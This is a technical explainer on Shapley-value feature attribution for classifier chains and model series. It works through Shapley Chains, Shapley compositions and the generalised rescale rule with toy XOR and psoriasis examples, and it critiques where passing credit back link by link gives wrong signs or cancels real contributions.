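We can also compute ordinary Shapley values for a single number that depends on all the outputs. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because a single number has no components to mix. A weighted sum of the outputs would add little, since by additivity its credits are the same weighted sum of the separate outputs' credits. The log-probability of a whole label set is more useful.

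Fix a label set y, usually the one the chain predicted. Taking logarithms turns the product in the chain rule into a sum:

log P(y | x) = log P(y1 | x) + log P(y2 | x, y1) + … + log P(ym | x, y1, …, ym−1)

If v(S) is the average of log P(y | x) when only the features in S are known, then v is a sum of games, one for each factor of P(y | x). Because Shapley values are additive, a feature's credit for the whole label set is the sum of its credits for the factors.

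Suppose the features x1 and x2 are fair coin flips, and we want to explain why a classifier chain gives the labels (1,1) a high probability when both features are 1. The first classifier gives y1 = 1 a probability of 0.8 if x1 = 1 and 0.2 if x1 = 0. Given y1 = 1, the second classifier gives y2 = 1 a probability of 0.8 if both features are 1, 0.4 if exactly one is, and 0.2 if neither is.

In base-2 logarithms, every doubling of a probability adds 1. Changing x1 from 0 to 1 quadruples the first factor and doubles the second, which adds 2 and 1 to their logarithms. Since x1 is already 1 in half of the background distribution, its credits are half as large:

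| Feature | Credit for log P(y1 = 1 given x) | Credit for log P(y2 = 1 given x, y1 = 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The probability of the label set is 0.8 · 0.8 = 0.64. The sum of 2 means that this probability is four times the background value of 0.16, which is the geometric mean over the four combinations of coins.

These credits measure something different from the credits for ŷ2. The second factor holds y1 at 1 throughout, even where the calculation sets x1 to 0 and the chain would probably predict y1 = 0, so the calculation never uses the second classifier's behaviour at y1 = 0. The 1.5 for x1 therefore measures how much x1 favours this combination of labels. None of it is an indirect contribution to ŷ2, including the 1 in the first column, which is credit for y1 itself.

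The split over factors also depends on the order of the labels. With exact probabilities, reversing the chain would not change the totals of 1.5 and 0.5, but it could change how they are divided between the factors. Trained classifiers approximate the probabilities, so the totals may change too.

An ordinary chain can miss the most probable label set, so an analyst may want to explain that set as well as the one the chain predicts. Subtracting one set's credits from the other's would explain why the chain gives one set a higher probability.

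Researchers explain generated text in a similar way. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) attributes the log-probability of a whole response, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). *TokenShapley* (2025) relies on the same additivity to sum the Shapley values for individual tokens in a response.

The split relies on taking logarithms before averaging. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) instead averages over the possible values of an omitted token and then takes the logarithm of the resulting probability. In the two-coin example, the label set's average probability is 0.27, but its two factors average 0.5 and 0.45, and the product of those averages is 0.225. The logarithms of the factors' averages therefore don't add up to the logarithm of the label set's average. However, averaging logarithms fails if any probability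 is 0, because log 0 is minus infinity, so the method can't explain the exact OR and XOR chains without first adding some uncertainty to their predictions.

### Class probabilities that sum to one

Outputs can also depend on each other because their probabilities must sum to one, as when a classifier assigns a flower to exactly one of several species. The ordinary credits of any feature i then sum to zero over the classes:

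Σk φi(pk) = φi(Σk pk) = φi(1) = 0

By additivity, a feature's Shapley values for the individual species probabilities add up to its Shapley value for the sum of those probabilities. That sum is always 1, and no feature can change a constant, so the total is zero by the dummy axiom. If a feature raises the probability of one species, it must therefore lower the probability of at least one other.

Even so, adding the credits one feature at a time can produce probabilities above 1 or below 0. For OR at (1,0), the average probabilities of "true" and "false" are 0.75 and 0.25. Adding the credits for x1 gives 1.125 and −0.125, and then adding the credits for x2 gives 1 and 0. In *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024) object to separate credits partly for this reason. They also argue that the ratios between class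 probabilities are what matter.

Their alternative, the Shapley composition, begins by converting the probabilities to log-ratios. With three classes, two numbers are enough:

z1 = (1/√2) · log(p1/p2)

z2 = √(2/3) · log(√(p1p2)/p3)

The first coordinate, z1, compares classes 1 and 2, and the second, z2, compares both of them with class 3. Adding two points in these coordinates is equivalent to multiplying their distributions class by class and rescaling the result to sum to one. The method averages z1 and z2 over the unknown features, computes an ordinary Shapley value for each, and converts each feature's pair of values back into three probabilities. Equal probabilities, which correspond to (0, 0), mean that the feature had no net effect. Multiplying the base distribution by each feature's distribution in turn, and rescaling each time, gives a valid distribution at every step.

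Suppose a classifier gives class A a weight of 4 if x1 = 1 and 1 otherwise, gives class B a weight of 4 if x2 = 1 and 1 otherwise, and always gives class C a weight of 1. It divides each weight by their sum to get probabilities. With fair coins as the background and (1,0) as the example:

| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution from averaged log-ratios | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
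| Shapley composition of x1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shapley composition of x2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Prediction | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Ordinary credit of x1 | +0.160 | −0.090 | −0.069 |
| Ordinary credit of x2 | +0.104 | −0.146 | +0.042 |

Multiplying the first three rows class by class gives 0.08, 0.02 and 0.02, which equal the prediction once rescaled to sum to 1. The composition of x1 has equal values for B and C because x1 never changes the ratio between them. Its ordinary credits for B and C differ because B is more probable on average, so the same proportional drop lowers its probability by more. Which version is more useful depends on whether the reader cares about ratios or about the probabilities themselves. A rise from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand is large as a ratio but may not matter in practice.

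The theorem of Biccari and colleagues also applies to the Shapley composition. Although each log-ratio involves several classes, the method only changes the payoff from probabilities to log-ratios and then treats each log-ratio separately. Noé and colleagues had already used vector-valued unanimity games to prove that their method is unique. Their theorem lists only linearity, symmetry and efficiency, but dividing the total change equally among all features also satisfies those three. Uniqueness also requires the dummy axiom, which the proof effectively uses when it assigns zero to players outside the coalition that defines each unanimity game.

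Noé and colleagues tried the method on a classifier of iris species, using a flower that it identified as versicolor. They measured each feature's overall strength by the length of its arrow in log-ratio coordinates. The arrows measured 1.27 for petal width and 1.02 for petal length, compared with 0.36 for sepal width and 0.28 for sepal length. The two petal arrows pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity 0.99), and petal length had almost no effect for or against virginica. The researchers acknowledge that these results are illustrations, and their estimation algorithm assumes that the features are independent.

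The labels in a classifier chain can occur together, so their separate probabilities need not sum to one. One could apply the method by treating each combination of labels as a class, but the number of classes grows quickly. The 14 labels of the yeast dataset, for example, have 16,384 combinations. With two labels, the log-ratio between (1,1) and (1,0) is log [P(y2 = 1 | x, y1 = 1) / P(y2 = 0 | x, y1 = 1)]. This ratio again holds y1 at 1, so it leaves out a feature's influence on ŷ2 through ŷ1.

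## How does the Shapley Chains method credit features through earlier outputs?

Ayad and colleagues propose Shapley Chains to recover indirect contributions. The method explains each classifier in the chain separately, with the earlier outputs as inputs, and then passes the credit for each earlier output back to the features that produced that output. Each feature therefore has a direct and an indirect contribution to every output after the first.

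The method works with any classifier that SHAP can explain. The analyst doesn't have to supply a causal diagram, because the chain already determines which predictions each classifier receives.

### The calculation, step by step

Shapley Chains first runs SHAP on every link in the chain. For output j, this gives a credit Φj(xi) to each feature xi and a credit Φj(ŷk) to each earlier output ŷk. Ayad and colleagues take Φj(xi) as the feature's direct contribution to output j.

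The second step turns the credits in each link into weights. The weight of an input u in link k is its share of the absolute credits:

Wk(u) = |Φk(u)| / (sum of |Φk| over all inputs of link k)

The third step works out what share of an earlier output's credit each feature should receive. The first output has only features as inputs, so the share is simply the weight, Z1(xi) = W1(xi). A later output may depend on a feature directly and through outputs before it, so its shares build on theirs:

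Zk(xi) = Wk(xi) + Σl<k Wk(ŷl) · Zl(xi)

The last step multiplies each earlier output's credit by the feature's share and adds up the results:

Indirectj(xi) = Σk<j Φj(ŷk) · Zk(xi)

In the invented psoriasis chain, suppose an inactive patient has a poor diet and no genetic risk. The patient's obesity score is 0.5 above average. Activity and diet each contribute 0.25, so each has a weight of ½. In the psoriasis link, predicted obesity gets +0.3, so activity and diet each get an indirect contribution of +0.15. Genetics keeps its direct contribution of −0.2. The whole-chain function gives the same credits.

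With three outputs, the formula for the last one expands to

Indirect3(xi) = Φ3(ŷ1) · W1(xi) + Φ3(ŷ2) · W2(xi) + Φ3(ŷ2) · W2(ŷ1) · W1(xi)

Each term is the credit from one route, which runs through ŷ1 alone, through ŷ2 alone, or through ŷ1 and then ŷ2. Suppose ŷ1 and ŷ2 have credits of 0.1 and 0.3 in the third link. If the feature's weight is 0.5 in the first link and 0.2 in the second, and ŷ1's weight in the second is 0.4, the three terms are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, for a total of 0.17.

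Shapley Chains preserves the total credit when it passes credit through earlier outputs. The first output's weights sum to 1 over the features. Each later output splits its credit between features and earlier outputs, and because the earlier outputs' shares already sum to 1 over the features, the later output's shares do too. The direct and indirect contributions to an output therefore add up to the difference between the prediction and its average, though the total can still be divided wrongly among the features. Biccari and colleagues describe a family of methods that redistribute relevance through a model's internal structure under "conservation rules", and Shapley Chains fits that description.

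### How many routes are there?

An indirect route from a feature to output j passes through at least one of the j − 1 earlier outputs, always in chain order. Each non-empty set of earlier outputs therefore defines exactly one route, so there are 2^(j−1) − 1 indirect routes. For the fourth output, each feature has 7 indirect routes and one direct route.

A diagram by Ayad and colleagues also shows 7, but their text gives the formula 2^j − 1, which gives 15. The formula would be right if the outputs were numbered from zero, like the counters in their pseudocode, but the surrounding text numbers them from one, so this is probably a slip. The method isn't affected because it never uses the count.

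The count also depends on each classifier receiving every earlier prediction. If AND and OR are both computed from the features alone and then passed to XOR, each feature has only two indirect routes to XOR, one through AND and one through OR.

The recursion avoids listing each route separately. In a full chain for the 14 labels of the yeast dataset, each feature has 8,191 indirect routes to the last output. The recursion covers all of them with 91 multiplications per feature, because it calculates each Zk once and reuses it. However, the analyst gets only a single number for each feature's indirect contribution and can't tell which routes it came from.

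### XOR at (1,0)

In the chain that computes XOR as OR − AND, the last link gives OR and AND +0.25 each for the example (1,0) and gives the features nothing. Shapley Chains divides the two credits as follows:

| | Credit of x1 | Credit of x2 | Weight of x1 | Weight of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| AND | 0.125 | −0.375 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

So x1 gets 0.25 · 0.75 + 0.25 · 0.25 = 0.25, and x2 gets the same. Both match the whole-chain credits. Unlike whole-chain attribution, the method also shows that all of this credit is indirect.

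The match is partly luck, because the method's errors on the two routes cancel out. If we keep the signs of the credits, x1 contributes +0.375 to XOR through OR and −0.125 through AND. The method instead gives it +0.1875 and +0.0625, but both pairs sum to 0.25. The errors also cancel for x2, and the totals are right on the other three inputs as well, so we can't detect a problem with the absolute values from this chain.

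### What the absolute values do

A chain with one earlier output does reveal it. Let ŷ1 be "x1 AND NOT x2", which is 1 only for the input (1,0), and let ŷ2 copy ŷ1. The features are again independent and each is 1 with probability 0.5, so both outputs average 0.25.

For the example (1,1), both outputs are 0. The four values of the whole-chain function are v(∅) = 0.25, v({1}) = 0.5, v({2}) = 0 and v({1,2}) = 0, which give

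φ1 = ½ (0.5 − 0.25) + ½ (0 − 0) = +0.125

φ2 = ½ (0 − 0.25) + ½ (0 − 0.5) = −0.375

That makes sense, because x1 = 1 favours a positive prediction and x2 = 1 rules it out. In the last link, ŷ1 gets a credit of −0.25. The absolute weights are 0.125/0.5 = 0.25 for x1 and 0.375/0.5 = 0.75 for x2, so Shapley Chains gives x1 −0.0625 and x2 −0.1875. These add up to the correct total of −0.25, but x1 now appears to count against the prediction.

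The cause is easy to see. Absolute weights are never negative, so every feature receives a share with the same sign as the earlier output's credit. A feature that pushed against the others gets a share of a result it opposed. The two kinds of weights agree only if all the credits for the earlier output have the same sign, which is true for two of the four inputs here:

| Example | Whole-chain credits (x1, x2) | Shapley Chains as written (x1, x2) |
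|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 0.375, 0.375 | 0.375, 0.375 |
| (0,1) | −0.125, −0.125 | −0.125, −0.125 |
| (1,1) | 0.125, −0.375 | −0.0625, −0.1875 |
| (0,0) | −0.375, 0.125 | −0.1875, −0.0625 |

In a real dataset with dozens of features, nearly every prediction will have some features pushing it up and others pushing it down, so disagreement should be normal.

A bar chart of average importance would not show that a sign had changed. Averaged over the four inputs, each feature's absolute credit is 0.25 for the whole chain and 0.1875 for Shapley Chains, so the Shapley Chains bars would be a quarter too short, but the two features would still tie.

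Ayad and colleagues say that they use absolute values for simplicity, and that raw Shapley values can replace them to show whether a feature favours or penalises the prediction. Contributions can still be negative with absolute values, although they write that all of them become positive, because the last step multiplies the weights by Φj(ŷk), which keeps its sign. Both contributions in the example are negative.

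### Signed weights

Using raw values means removing the absolute values from both the numerator and the denominator. At (1,1), the weights become 0.125/(−0.25) = −0.5 and −0.375/(−0.25) = 1.5. Multiplying them by −0.25 gives the whole-chain credits, +0.125 and −0.375. Removing the absolute values from the numerator alone would be worse than keeping them in both places, because it gives −0.0625 and +0.1875, which have the wrong signs and the wrong total.

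Signed weights give the whole-chain answer whenever the last link is linear and the earlier outputs depend only on the features. Write the last link as

ŷj = c + Σi ai · xi + Σk bk · ŷk

and let Δk be the difference between ŷk and its average. Under the marginal rule, ŷk gets a credit of bk · Δk. Let φi(ŷk) be the credit of feature i for ŷk. By efficiency, these credits sum to Δk, so the signed weight of feature i is φi(ŷk)/Δk. Its share of the earlier output's credit is then

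bk · Δk · φi(ŷk)/Δk = bk · φi(ŷk)

Adding the direct contribution, where E[xi] is the feature's average, gives

ai · (xi − E[xi]) + Σk bk · φi(ŷk)

By additivity, this is the Shapley value of feature i for the whole-chain function. The classifiers for the earlier outputs can be any kind, as long as they receive only features. If some also receive earlier outputs, those links must be linear too, and Δ then cancels at each step. The rescale rule for neural networks is also based on dividing by Δk.

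Classifiers are rarely linear in this sense. Logistic regression is linear only in its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The result covers a logistic regression in the last link if the analyst explains its log-odds rather than its predicted probability, and explains each earlier output in exactly the form that the chain passes on.

Signed weights are undefined when Δk is zero. For example, suppose a patient in the psoriasis chain is inactive but eats well, and has an obesity score of 0.5, exactly average. The activity feature raised the score by 0.25 and the diet feature lowered it by 0.25, so the signed weights would be 0.25/0 and −0.25/0. The psoriasis link gives predicted obesity a credit of 0, so the formula multiplies 0 by an undefined number. The whole-chain credits are +0.15 for activity and −0.15 for diet. The absolute weights are defined, at ½ each, but multiplying them by 0 gives 0, so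 the original equations lose both contributions.

If Δk is close to zero but not exactly zero, the signed weights are very large, but when the last link is linear, they are multiplied by a correspondingly small credit. The simplest fix for a linear link is to skip the division and multiply φi(ŷk) by the coefficient bk.

How often the denominator is exactly zero depends on the background. A yes-or-no output can't equal its average over many examples unless it is the same for all of them. With a single baseline, the explained example often has the same output as the baseline, which makes the denominator zero. In the OR example from the first section, the baseline (0,1) and the explained example (1,0) have the same output, so the features' credits of 0.5 and −0.5 sum to zero.

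Absolute weights are undefined only when every input to a link has zero credit. For example, a logistic regression that predicts XOR from the two coins has a coefficient of zero for both, so each coin's weight is 0/0. The model's output never changes, so it gets no credit in later links either, and software can safely set the product to zero.

### AND, OR and XOR in all six orders

Ayad and colleagues tested the method on the three logical functions with logistic regression, training on 80% of the data and explaining the predictions for the rest. When XOR came last in the chain, they first trained separate models for AND and OR on x1 and x2, then added both models' predictions to the inputs for XOR. For comparison, they applied SHAP to three separate logistic regressions, and it gave x1 and x2 no credit for XOR.

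Across the six possible orders, the features' contributions to XOR depend on its position. If XOR comes last, both features contribute to it only indirectly, and swapping AND and OR makes no difference. If it comes second, after either AND or OR, both features contribute directly and indirectly. If it comes first, neither feature contributes to it.

The exact linear formulas for XOR show what to expect in each case. For the example (1,0), with the credits of x1 and x2 in that order:

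| Order | Formula for XOR | Direct | Indirect as written | Total as written | Total with signed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR last | OR − AND | 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| OR, XOR, AND | 2·OR − x1 − x2 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0.375, 0.125 | −0.125, 0.625 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| AND, XOR, OR | x1 + x2 − 2·AND | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.125, 0.375 | 0.625, −0.125 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| XOR first | constant 0.5 | 0, 0 | none | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

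The pattern of direct and indirect contributions agrees with the experiment. But when XOR is in the middle of the chain, the equations as written give the two features very different totals, one of them negative, even though both features matter equally to the whole chain. The absolute values cause this error, since using signed weights instead gives each feature a total of 0.25.

When XOR is last in the chain, the finding that x1 and x2 contribute only indirectly also depends on how the last classifier was trained. Other weights would predict XOR equally well but give x1 and x2 direct contributions. Logistic regression software commonly penalises large squared weights, and for balanced data this penalty selects the solution with zero weight on x1 and x2.

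The type of classifier matters even more. Read and colleagues discuss chain structure with the same three functions and point out that a decision tree can learn all of them in any order. A tree for XOR could use x1 and x2 directly, even with AND and OR available, so its indirect contributions might be zero in every order. Ayad and colleagues used logistic regression, which cannot predict XOR without an earlier output. They say they chose it for its accuracy on XOR compared with classifiers such as decision trees.

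The zero credits are accurate for the chains with XOR first, just as they are for a separate logistic regression. Changing the order changes the model, and the credits change with it. The Shapley Chains paper instead describes the chains with XOR first as ignoring the importance of the features because information about the other outputs is missing.

### Averaging over orders

Ayad and colleagues suggest averaging a feature's contributions over all possible chains to get a single score that doesn't depend on the order. They report results for individual orders, but the exact formulas above show what an average would look like.

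Of the six chain orders, two put XOR first, two put it in the middle and two put it last. At (1,0), with signed weights, x1's total credit for XOR is 0.25 in four orders and 0 in the other two, so its average is 1/6, and x2's is the same. No single chain gives credits of 1/6. The averaged credits describe a model that runs all six chains and averages their predictions. Four of the chains predict 1 and the other two predict 0.5, so this model predicts 5/6. That is 1/3 above XOR's average of 0.5, which equals the sum of the two credits.

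Additivity guarantees this whenever the totals equal whole-chain credits: the average of several models' Shapley values is the Shapley value of their average prediction. (The equations as written also average 1/6 here, because the errors in the two middle orders cancel.)

*Multi-location gram-positive and gram-negative bacterial protein subcellular localization using gene ontology* describes one such model, which averages the scores of several randomly ordered classifier chains to predict where in a bacterial cell a protein is found. Averaging the chains' credits would suit that model, but not an ensemble that takes a majority vote, which is how Read and colleagues combined 45 chains on the song data. In the XOR example, four of the six chains are always right, so a majority vote computes XOR exactly and each feature should get a credit of 0.25.

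Averaging over chain orders can also hide large direct contributions. The direct contribution of x1 to XOR is −0.5 in one order, +0.5 in another and 0 in the remaining four. These average to 0, so a reader who sees only the average might conclude that x1 never influences XOR directly.

If an analyst plans to use only one chain, that chain's credits are the relevant ones. Averaging over every order soon becomes impossible as the number of labels grows. 14 labels have about 87 billion orders, so the analyst would have to average over a sample of them.

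Researchers often choose the order of the outputs in a chain for accuracy. *Plasma infrared fingerprinting with machine learning enables single-measurement multi-phenotype health screening* describes a chain of five logistic regressions that predict health conditions from infrared measurements of blood plasma. The order affected the chain's performance, so the researchers searched all 120 possible orders. Zhang et al. (2025), in *Evolutionary Classifier Chain for Multi-Dimensional Classification*, use an evolutionary search instead, for outputs that can have more than two values. Their method also selects a separate set of features for each output. A feature dropped from one output's classifier can't contribute to that output directly, but it may still contribute through an earlier output.

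Choosing the chain's order for accuracy also determines which contributions can be indirect. The first output in any chain has no indirect contributions because no output precedes it, and a slightly less accurate order might reverse which of two outputs comes earlier.

### The Adult Income experiment

The second experiment used Adult Income, a public dataset of more than 32,500 people. Ayad and colleagues removed race, education and native country, then predicted sex, occupation and income from the remaining features. They tried several kinds of classifier in the chain and chose logistic regression based on Hamming loss. They again compared Shapley Chains with SHAP applied to separate logistic regressions.

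In the chain that predicted sex first, weekly working hours contributed more to predicted occupation indirectly than directly. Ayad and colleagues explain that sex is related to occupation, so some of the credit for predicted sex goes to the features used to predict it. The indirect contribution means that hours changed the model's prediction of sex, which in turn changed its prediction of occupation. It doesn't mean that working hours affect a person's actual sex. Relationship status also contributed indirectly to predicted occupation.

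Shapley Chains changed some feature rankings. Capital gains ranked fourth with separate classifiers, ahead of the type of employer, but ranked below it with Shapley Chains in all three output orders tested. Ayad and colleagues considered this more sensible. One of the orders predicted income and sex before occupation. The ranking of features stayed broadly the same across these orders, but the size of the contributions varied.

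Contributions were also larger with Shapley Chains than with separate classifiers in all three orders. Ayad and colleagues say this confirms that separate explanations miss some contributions.

### Do larger credits mean more complete ones?

By the efficiency property of Shapley values, two explanations of the same prediction have equal totals if they use the same background, no matter how many contributions each separates out. Larger bars in a chart must therefore have a cause other than the number of contributions.

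One possible source is cancellation between a feature's direct and indirect contributions, which can have opposite signs. Stacking their absolute values counts both in full. Suppose a chain computes XOR as x1 + x2 − 2·AND. Averaged over the four inputs, each feature has an absolute direct contribution of 0.5 and, by the equations as written, an absolute indirect contribution of 0.375, so its stacked bar would be 0.875 high. In the chain that computes XOR as OR − AND, the bar would be 0.25 high. Both chains make the same predictions, and each feature's whole-chain credit is 0.25 in size for every input. The longer bars show a larger direct effect partly offset by an indirect one, but no influence that the shorter bars missed.

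Another source is the models themselves. Separate logistic regressions and a chain are different classifiers, and one may make predictions that vary more. The scale of the charts is also uncertain, because Ayad and colleagues mention normalising the contributions from the chain but not those from the separate classifiers.

Comparing Shapley Chains with whole-chain SHAP values would have been more informative, since both explain the same model. For XOR, whole-chain attribution also credits both features, so the published comparison shows an advantage only over separate logistic regressions. Shapley Chains differs from whole-chain attribution by dividing credit into direct and indirect contributions, and neither experiment measures whether that division is accurate.

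Ayad and colleagues state that they rely on human explanation to validate their results. For the logical functions, readers know which features matter and can check that x1 and x2 receive credit. For Adult Income, readers judge whether the rankings seem reasonable. Their expectations about income and occupation may not match what the classifier learned, so an explanation can look sensible and still be wrong about the model.

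To test whether the credits are faithful to the model's behaviour, one could replace a feature with background values, recompute every prediction in the chain, and check whether the output changes as the credits imply. One could also add up each feature's direct and indirect contributions and compare the sum with its whole-chain Shapley value, which would take little computation. On the "x1 AND NOT x2" chain, this comparison shows that the method gives x1's credit the wrong sign. The paper reports neither test.

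### Later work

No later study appears to have tested or extended Shapley Chains. Ayad and colleagues proposed applying it to numeric outputs and studying whether it preserves the relationships between outputs. Ayad's *Publications* page lists one later paper, which evaluates existing explanation methods for cervical cancer risk.

Researchers who build chains still tend to report the credit given to earlier outputs without passing it back to the input features. Chu, Wang and colleagues (*Development and validation of interpretable multidomain models for multi‐pathology prediction*, 2026) trained a chain to predict seven brain pathologies from information collected years before death, using data from 1,463 people whose brains were later examined at autopsy. The chain passes probabilities from one classifier to the next in a fixed order, starting with Alzheimer's disease pathology. Its classifiers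 are explainable boosting machines, which learn how the prediction changes with each input and so provide each input's contribution without SHAP.

The earlier outputs accounted for 25.2% of the contributions to predicted hippocampal sclerosis, a loss of cells in a brain region important for memory, and 19.6% of those to predicted amyloid build-up in blood vessels. The chain's AUC was 0.05 to 0.09 higher than that of separate classifiers of the same kind for every pathology.

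Chu and colleagues list these percentages separately from those of the 29 features. Passing them back would raise the features' shares. For example, the APOE gene, a known risk factor for Alzheimer's, accounted for 17.0% of the contributions to predicted amyloid build-up, and predicted Alzheimer's pathology accounted for 9.5%. APOE also accounted for 11.4% of the contributions to predicted Alzheimer's pathology, which comes first in the chain and so depends only on features. Multiplying 9.5% by 11.4% gives about 1.1%, which would raise APOE's share to roughly 18%. This figure is rough because Shapley Chains multiplies the credits for each person before averaging, and because average shares don't show whether the direct and indirect contributions had the same sign.

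## What goes wrong when credit is passed back one classifier at a time?

A classifier chain is one kind of series of models, in which one model's output becomes an input to the next. Lenders also use such series, as when a bank buys a credit score from another company and feeds it into its own model of loan risk. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) introduced the generalised rescale rule to explain these series. Like Shapley Chains, the rule explains each model separately and passes credit back to the features, but it keeps the signs of the credits and handles one baseline at a time.

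The rule is fast and always preserves the total credit, but it can divide that total wrongly and even credit a feature that never changes the final output.

### The rule, one baseline at a time

For a chain of two classifiers, an explained example x and a baseline b, the rule gives feature i the credit

Φ2(xi) + Φ1(xi) · Φ2(ŷ1) / [ŷ1(x) − ŷ1(b)]

Here Φ1 and Φ2 are credits in the first classifier and the last link, both relative to b. The first term is the feature's own credit in the last link. The second term divides the credit of ŷ1 by the change in ŷ1 to get the credit per unit of change, then multiplies this by the feature's credit for changing ŷ1. If ŷ1 is the same for the example and the baseline, the rule sets the fraction to 0. The final credits are averages over all the baselines.

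In the invented psoriasis chain, we compare an inactive patient with a poor diet to an active person who eats well. Neither has the genetic risk. The patient's obesity score is 1 rather than 0, and activity and diet each get a credit of 0.5 for that difference. The patient's psoriasis score is 0.6 rather than 0. Predicted obesity gets a credit of 0.6 for its change of 1, so activity and diet each get 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.3 for the psoriasis score.

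In a longer chain, the rule starts at the last classifier and works backwards. It passes ŷ2's credit back to the features and ŷ1, adds ŷ1's share to the credit ŷ1 already had, and then passes that total back to the features.

Chen and colleagues average over many baselines because a single one can hide important features. They show this with a neural network that classifies small photographs. With an all-black image as the only baseline, black pixels got little credit even when they made up the object, because they barely differed from the baseline. With 1,000 random training images as baselines, those pixels got much more credit.

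Each model in the series can have its own explanation algorithm. Chen and colleagues use the exact formula for linear models, TreeSHAP for tree-based models, and DeepLIFT for neural networks. DeepLIFT is an approximation, and it introduced the original rescale rule.

### Why the total stays the same

By efficiency, the features' credits for ŷ1 sum to its change, ŷ1(x) − ŷ1(b). Adding up what the rule passes back therefore gives

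Σi Φ1(xi) · Φ2(ŷ1) / [ŷ1(x) − ŷ1(b)] = Φ2(ŷ1)

All the credit assigned to ŷ1 passes to the features. In a longer chain, the same step applies to each earlier output in turn, so the total credit never changes. By efficiency, this total equals the difference between the final predictions for x and b. Averaged over baselines, it equals the difference between the prediction for x and the average prediction.

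The equation doesn't cover the case where ŷ1 has the same value in x and b. The published proof assumes only efficiency, which isn't enough for this case, but adding the dummy axiom is. Swapping one value of ŷ1 for the other never changes the last link's output, so ŷ1 gets no credit under that axiom and none can be lost.

### The consumer-scoring experiment

Chen and colleagues tested the rule on HELOC, a dataset of homeowners' anonymised applications for lines of credit secured on their homes. The models predict whether an applicant will repay within two years. The researchers kept 22 of the 23 features, removing an external risk estimate because it was itself an opaque score.

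A 2021 preprint, *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, describes how the researchers divided these features. Three features about when the applicant opened credit accounts go into a tree-based model that produces a "fraud score". Nine others, mostly about payment history, go into a neural network that produces a "credit score". The bank's model, also tree-based, receives both scores and the remaining ten features. It had an AUC of 0.681. The fraud score is a stand-in, since the researchers trained its model to predict repayment, not fraud.

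The experiment covered 1,000 applicants and used 100 baselines. Explaining the bank's model alone showed that the fraud score and the credit score were extremely important, which would not help an applicant who doesn't know what goes into them. Passing the credit back to the scores' inputs showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on the months since their last missed payment.

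Oddly, a low number of months counted in the applicant's favour. This may be because the dataset uses negative codes for special cases such as having no missed payments. Chen and colleagues treat the result as sensible, which shows how easily people can find a plausible explanation for a list of important features.

They also ran an ablation test. For each applicant, they replaced the five features with the most positive credits by background values and measured how far the prediction fell. They then repeated the test with the five most negative, which should make the prediction rise. The rule performed about as well as the best alternatives, KernelSHAP and IME, which estimate whole-chain Shapley values by sampling, and it was several orders of magnitude faster than either. Compared with LIME, which fits a simple model around each example, the rule did much better on the test and was about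 ten times faster.

In another experiment, a neural network extracted features from images of handwritten digits and a tree-based model used them to recognise zeros. On a similar test, the rule performed as well as IME and better than KernelSHAP and LIME, and it was about ten times faster than the fastest of these methods.

These results are encouraging, but ablation mainly tests whether a method ranks the right features highest and doesn't compare the credits with exact Shapley values. In a dissertation that includes this work, Hugh Chen (2022) acknowledges that researchers have no definitive way to evaluate feature attributions.

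The loan experiment is also easier than a classifier chain because each feature enters only one of the three models, so the series could produce any combination of scores and bank features that the explanation uses. In a classifier chain, every classifier receives the same features, so some combinations are impossible.

### Explaining models that companies won't share

KernelSHAP and similar methods need to run the whole series many times on altered inputs. If a bank, a fraud-scoring company and a credit-scoring company each keep their model secret, nobody can do that.

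With the generalised rescale rule, the bank explains its own model and sends each company the credit that its score received. The company divides this credit by the change in its score, multiplies the ratio by its own feature credits, and sends the results back. The bank can then give the applicant an explanation in terms of the original features. No company has to reveal its model, but they all have to cooperate and use the same baselines, because dividing the credit by the change in score is only meaningful if both are measured against the same person.

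Chen and colleagues knew of no other method that could explain a series split between institutions in this way. This argument for their method rarely applies to classifier chains, because one organisation usually trains and runs the whole chain.

### When opposing effects cancel

In the earlier fair-coin chain where ŷ1 is "x1 AND NOT x2" and ŷ2 copies it, the whole-chain credits for the example (1,1) are +0.125 for x1 and −0.375 for x2. The rule gives 0 and −0.25:

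| Baseline | ŷ1 at baseline | Whole-chain credits (x1, x2) | Credits from the rule (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0, −1 | 0, −1 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.125, −0.375 | 0, −0.25 |

The whole error comes from the baseline (0,0). Changing x1 to 1 first turns the output on, and then changing x2 to 1 turns it off. The first classifier's credits, +0.5 for x1 and −0.5 for x2, reflect both effects. But ŷ1 starts and ends at 0, so the last link gives it no credit, and the rule passes none back to x1 or x2 even though both influenced the output.

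Adding up the credits would not reveal the mistake, because both columns sum to −0.25.

This can happen even if every model is linear. Chen and colleagues prove that the rule gives exact Shapley values for a series of linear models, but the proof divides by the change in each intermediate output, so it holds only when that change is not zero. The psoriasis patient who is inactive but eats well has an obesity score of 0.5, and so does someone who is active but eats poorly. With the second person as the baseline, the activity and diet credits should be +0.3 and −0.3, but the rule gives 0 for both. When the four equally likely combinations of activity and diet are used as baselines, the rule's average credits are +0.075 and −0.075, half the correct +0.15 and −0.15.

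With continuous features such as weight or blood pressure, two people rarely have exactly the same intermediate score, so the linear result almost always holds.

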